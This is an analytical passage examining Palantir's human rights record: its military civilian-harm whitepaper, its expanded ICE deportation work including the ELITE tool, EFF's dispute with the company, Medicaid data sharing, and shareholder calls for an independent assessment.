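The company seems to have recognised this. In November 2026 it circulated its "Palantir Civilian Harm Mitigation Technical Whitepaper" among US officials and military experts, TIME reported in *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, Palantir promises capabilities that will help to "proactively" identify and reduce harm to civilians, and the features appear to address flaws that contributed to the Minab strike. Experts on international law and armed conflict criticised the pitch. TIME also noted that outsiders can hardly assess the claims without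 independent oversight of the software.

The timing also suggests a political motive. Palantir circulated the paper a week after Democrats won the midterm elections. The company had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser, and Democrats were preparing to investigate its government contracts, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). The features could be useful even if Palantir's motives are mixed, but they will achieve little if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings.

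AI could protect civilians by comparing each target record with the latest imagery and flagging a new wall or playground that a tired analyst would miss. Lauren Spink of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI might improve militaries' record on civilian casualties, though she agreed that "humans should remain accountable".

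Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined US strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Project Maven's early AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the AI arrived in December 2017. In the next two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

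This comparison cannot show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there had previously needed to meet a "near certainty" standard. The figures also concern early image-recognition software, not the platform the military used in Iran. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so researchers cannot make the more useful comparison between similar strikes with and without it.

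Congress could demand that information. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers for assessing Palantir's promises would cover how old the intelligence behind each approved target was, how often officers overrode a warning, and who allowed them to.

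## The team's commitments and the work for ICE

Palantir has worked for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, since 2010. In 2020 it told Amnesty International that it worked only with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that investigates crimes such as drug smuggling and child exploitation. It added that its software did not facilitate civil enforcement by Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch that arrests and deports people. According to the New York City Comptroller, Palantir said it had "purposefully" declined to contract with ERO because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". Palantir took on work for ERO in spring 2025.

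Campaigners had never accepted that the two branches were separate in practice. Mijente, a Latino campaign group, wrote that anyone in ICE could use Palantir's software, and that arrests it enabled in workplace raids put people in immigration detention. Amnesty International, in *Palantir Technologies Contracts Raise Human Rights Concerns Before NYSE Direct Listing* (2020), concluded that Palantir was failing to carry out human rights due diligence on its ICE contracts. Still, the refusal to work for ERO was one of the few concrete limits Palantir had described in public, and the company had given a human rights reason for it. A company may drop such a limit, but it should be able to explain what happened to the human rights risk behind it.

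### How the work for ERO began

Palantir explained the change to its staff on an internal wiki page, which the technology news site 404 Media obtained and published in full in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. Palantir traces the new work partly to a failed software project. Until late 2022, HSI analysts used a Palantir system called FALCON, which had almost 3,700 active users. HSI then replaced it with RAVEn, its own system, which was still in development. Palantir kept only Investigative Case Management (ICM), where agents store their case records.

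Palantir wrote that by autumn 2024 RAVEn had only a very small fraction of FALCON's users. Palantir had a commercial interest in making this claim, but a government audit later supported it. Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that HSI spent more than $150 million on RAVEn, and that in August 2026 an inspector general reported that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it.

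HSI approached Palantir again in late 2024 about commercial software for investigations. By March 2025, under a new administration, the request had grown to cover all of ICE. Palantir spent three weeks on a prototype that showed agents the location and criminal history of people with a final order of removal. ICE then expanded the ICM contract to cover about six more months of work, in a deal that NPR put at $30 million. Bowman later pointed out that negotiations for this pilot began under President Biden. That fits the wiki's chronology, but the 2024 talks it describes were about investigations, and the focus on deportation came later.

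The expanded contract had three tasks:

- **Enforcement prioritisation and targeting.** Palantir would combine existing law enforcement data into leads, which ICE could use to decide whom to pursue.
- **Self-deportation tracking.** The software would record who had left the United States voluntarily, which should also save officers from looking for people who had gone.
- **Immigration lifecycle operations.** ICE would see information about people in detention or facing removal alongside the available space in facilities and transport, so that it could plan deportations.

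The third task, planning where to hold people and how to move them, marks a clear change. Palantir once defended itself against Mijente by stating that it "plays no role in supporting detention facilities management" in any federal agency. This planning comes close to that role, even if ICE still runs the buildings.

### The risks Palantir described to its staff

Palantir told its employees that its software could reduce harm in three main ways. The first was better data. ICE's records were scattered and officers did not fully trust them, so an officer might arrest someone whose legal status had changed. Palantir planned near real-time updates that would include changes in a person's favour. The second was coordination, because agencies that share information are less likely to duplicate each other's work or respond disproportionately. The third was transparency. Palantir said it was working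 with ICE on privacy impact assessments, in which an agency explains what personal data a system uses and how it protects that data, and on the legally required public notices for systems of records.

Better data could prevent mistakes, but it also makes deportation more efficient, and it does not protect people whom the government has identified correctly but whose detention would violate their human rights. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at the advocacy group Just Futures Law, told 404 Media that Palantir's language about fair treatment "inverts the reality". She cited a Maryland father whom the government had deported even though courts had decided he could stay. Software that displays court orders might stop officials from deporting someone like him by mistake, but it would not stop them from choosing to ignore an order.

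Palantir admitted some of this, writing that "many risks will not be within our means to address," that some were structural, and that anyone willing to do the work had to accept them. It expected failures in the removal process. This is more candid than most of the company's public statements, but Palantir did not list the risks it was accepting or say how much harm would make it stop.

The PCL team, company leaders and lawyers were to "remain in close contact" with the engineers on the project, look for new concerns and help put safeguards in place. This gave the team a continuing role, which is better than a single review before signing. The wiki page does not mention any power to pause the work.

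### The former employees' letter

In May 2025, thirteen former employees published a letter condemning Palantir's work with the Trump administration. NPR reported that they included software engineers, managers and one person who had worked in the PCL team. They wrote that they had believed in the company's code of conduct, with its promises to protect the vulnerable and develop AI responsibly, but that its principles "have now been violated".

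The 13 signatures are a poor guide to how many former employees agree with the letter, because Palantir asks most departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and many keep company shares. Still, 13 is a tiny number compared with the company's workforce at the time, about 4,000. The letter also covered much more than ICE, including Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government, and NPR did not report that any signatory had worked on the ERO project. The letter shows that at least one person who knew the team from the inside had lost confidence in the company, but it does not show what the team had advised about ICE.

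### ELITE

In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed a tool that came out of this work. ELITE maps possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. It draws addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that five ICE officials told The Intercept the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone.

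The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions. DHS therefore does not classify it as "high impact" AI, which would bring stricter risk management, as Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan explain in *From Records to Raids* (2026). But an address can determine which door officers knock on, and that decision is significant for the people who live there, whatever happens later in court.

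### EFF's questions and Bowman's reply

EFF published a critical report on Palantir's immigration work on 15 January 2026. Palantir disputed it, the two sides talked on 2 February, and EFF sent the company a letter. EFF asked what due diligence Palantir had done when it first contracted with ICE and DHS, and how it had reviewed the work since. It also asked how Palantir had responded to reports of misuse, and whether it had used contract terms, outside oversight or the threat of termination to prevent harm.

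Bowman answered on 6 March. Palantir (2026) defended engagement over withdrawal and gave two examples, neither from immigration, of treating the law as only "the floor". The company had designed for the principles of the EU's data protection regulation before they became law, and it had built humanitarian law into its defence platform though no customer required it.

EFF replied in April that Palantir had given a legal answer to a human rights question. In discussing ICE, Bowman relied largely on data sharing agreements, government oversight and the Privacy Act of 1974, all of which belong to the legal minimum. EFF concluded that Palantir's own commitments, read in good faith, should lead it to end the ICE contract.

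EFF accepted one correction from Bowman, agreeing that the available evidence supported his statement that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was not a Palantir customer. But Bowman also wrote that Palantir had not ruled out working with CBP and saw "many places" where its software could help. Although he had told Amnesty in 2020 that Palantir had declined CBP contracts over human rights concerns, the company evidently no longer treated that refusal as binding.

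### The master database and the records on protesters

Bowman denied that Palantir was building a "master database" to unify records across the federal government. He wrote that each customer's copy of the software is legally and technically separate, and that such a project would be "an existential threat to our business". EFF replied that it had never alleged a single central database. It was concerned that ICE could search data from many sources through one interface, which may feel much the same to an agent as searching a single database.

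The two accounts are compatible. Bowman himself wrote that Palantir helps ICE bring in data from other parts of DHS and "limited data" from other departments. Keeping ICE's copy separate from the health department's, for example, prevents one agency from browsing the other's files, but it doesn't affect records the health department has already sent to ICE.

Bowman's second denial has a similar problem. EFF had cited an officer who scanned the faces of protesters and observers and threatened to add them to a "nice little database". Bowman replied that Palantir was not involved in any database for tracking protesters and knew of none. In court filings that became public in October 2026, plaintiffs in a Maine class action allege that federal agents compiled dossiers on people who had observed or protested against ICE. Chen reported the allegations in *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database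 to compile dossiers on protestors* (2026).

According to InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026), the plaintiffs say that agents entered photographs and number plates in ICM and labelled some people as threats to law enforcement or professional protesters. DHS called the lawsuit baseless and denied having a database that labels and tracks domestic terrorists. If the plaintiffs are right, Bowman's statement could still be literally true, because agents can store records on protesters in an ordinary case system without anyone building a special one. EFF had more usefully asked what Palantir had done to prevent such use of its tools.

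### Whom ELITE finds

The sharpest factual dispute was over how ICE uses ELITE. Bowman wrote that ICE uses it to find the likely addresses of "specific individuals", such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and not to look for places where many potential detainees live. EFF pointed to sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Repression as a service* quotes an ICE official explaining, "You're going to go to a more dense population".

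According to the judge's opinion in the Oregon case, officers looked for areas with many people who had an "immigration nexus", a term that could cover anyone who had once dealt with the immigration authorities, including immigrants who had since become citizens. Testimony also described ELITE's leads as, "generally speaking", "not accurate", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. One case cannot establish how accurate the tool is nationwide. The errors may come from the agencies' data rather than Palantir's software, but data quality was the first benefit Palantir had promised its own staff.

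EFF also quoted a leaked user guide that has instructions for operators in "Special Operations" to switch off filters to "display all targets" in a dataset. The guide is harder for Palantir to dismiss than the testimony, because it concerns what the product lets officers do. An officer who switches off the filters is following the manual, not departing from the tool's purpose as they would be by misusing an address search. Palantir could require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for that step, but Bowman did not mention whether it does.

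In May 2026 a senior ICE official said at a trade show in Phoenix that Palantir's systems effectively put a list of 20 million people on officers' iPhones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. ICE may not intend to arrest everyone on the list, but a list that long is hard to reconcile with a tool for priority cases.

EFF also noted that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people who had no criminal history or removal order. That figure covers all of ICE, and nobody has published how many of those arrests began with ELITE.

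### Medicaid data

EFF objected in particular to ICE's use of data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and complained that Bowman had identified no specific legal basis for it. Federal judge Vince Chhabria had provided a partial basis in December 2025, when he ruled that health officials could give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued to stop the sharing.

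The officials went further than the ruling allowed. In January they sent ICE data on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir, as Joffe-Block reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May. ICE had to delete the data, but a later search found that half a dozen users still had copies. Government lawyers said ICE had sent the file to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. Palantir did not immediately tell NPR whether it had deleted its own copy.

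The filings, as NPR described them, do not indicate that Palantir knew it should not have the data. But the episode weakens Bowman's assurance that legal and technical requirements govern any sharing Palantir facilitates. The company's deletion tools also could not reach a file that somebody had saved from a chat outside its platform.

Even lawful sharing might require more than an agreement between agencies. A federal law on computer matching requires an agency to notify people and let them verify their information before it acts against them because of a match. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that ICE had given ELITE's targets that chance, although they say it is unclear whether the law covers the tool. A chance to correct an old address would be especially valuable if the leads are as unreliable as the Oregon testimony suggests.

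### Audit logs and access

Bowman's main answer to concerns about misuse was the audit log, which he called "indelible". EFF replied that authoritarian governments have kept thorough records of their abuses, and that logs protect people only if they lead to changes in the design, the access rules or the contract.

The rules on access to ELITE appear to have been loose. ICE rapidly hired more than 12,000 employees, and one new deportation officer told The Intercept that recruits could open the app "without full background clearance". Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said that this allowed unvetted staff to misuse sensitive data. A background check might have kept an unsuitable recruit away from the data, whereas a log would record the recruit's searches.

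According to Loftus, the government also never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. Publishing it was the government's job, but Palantir had cited its work on such documents as a safeguard when it justified the project to staff, and it kept supplying the tool without a published assessment.

Most of EFF's accountability questions remained open after the exchange. Bowman described a general framework for assessing risk but did not say what due diligence Palantir had done on the ICE contracts, which reports of misuse it had received, or what it had changed in response. He cited confidentiality and wrote that many of EFF's questions came from misunderstanding the product. Confidentiality may explain why Palantir cannot describe a particular investigation, but it is a weaker reason for not saying how often the company reviews a contract. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights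 Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law has since sued ICE for records about ELITE.

### The request for an independent assessment

Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, had tried to get answers through the board. He oversees the investments of the city's five public pension systems, which hold Palantir shares. In February 2026, he requested an outside review of the DHS work and asked Palantir to publish the findings that were not commercially sensitive. In the request, he called the move into ERO's operations a "stark reversal" of the 2020 position.

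Levine also argued that directors usually learn about risks from management, so they need another source. Palantir had no lead independent director and had not disclosed who chaired the committee responsible for governance. He asked for a written response, but neither side appears to have published one.

The city's pension funds then backed the proposal by the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace for a published human rights impact assessment, as did Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and CalPERS, California's public pension fund. The proposal won only 12.47% of the total vote in June, according to PRI. The filers calculated that a majority of outside shareholders supported it, assuming that all insiders voted against. That majority had little chance of prevailing because, under the rules in Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), special shares can bring the combined votes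 of the three founders and their affiliates to just under half of the votes present.

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who refiled the proposal in October, say Palantir still refuses to conduct the assessment and again cites confidentiality. Confidentiality is a reason to remove details before publication, but it does not obviously prevent the board from commissioning a private review by someone with the necessary security clearance.

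### New contracts in 2026

Palantir's work for ICE has grown. In June, ICE paid Palantir about $45.8 million to modernise the agency's case management system. In August, Cox reported in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (2026) that ICE wanted to feed records from LexisNexis, a large data broker, into a Palantir system. Palantir can still accurately say it is not a data broker, but its software would make a broker's data more useful to ICE.

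In October ICE cancelled a competition for a contract worth $5 million to $10 million to support its visa-vetting records, and decided to move them to Foundry. Tang reports that ICE's five-page justification gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. In 2022 an inspector general found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files did not contain enough support for the analysts' conclusions, and all three resulting recommendations were still open in October 2026. Moving the records to a better platform will not correct poorly supported conclusions, and may make them look more reliable to the next officer who reads them.

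Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that ICE's dependence on Palantir could become a standing excuse for awarding the company contracts without competition. That dependence also gives Palantir bargaining power. ICE has given up on RAVEn and would struggle to replace Palantir quickly, so the company could demand checks on imported records, or vetting for everyone who opens ELITE, as a condition of further work. Bowman defended engagement at length in his letter to EFF but named no conditions that Palantir had set for ICE.
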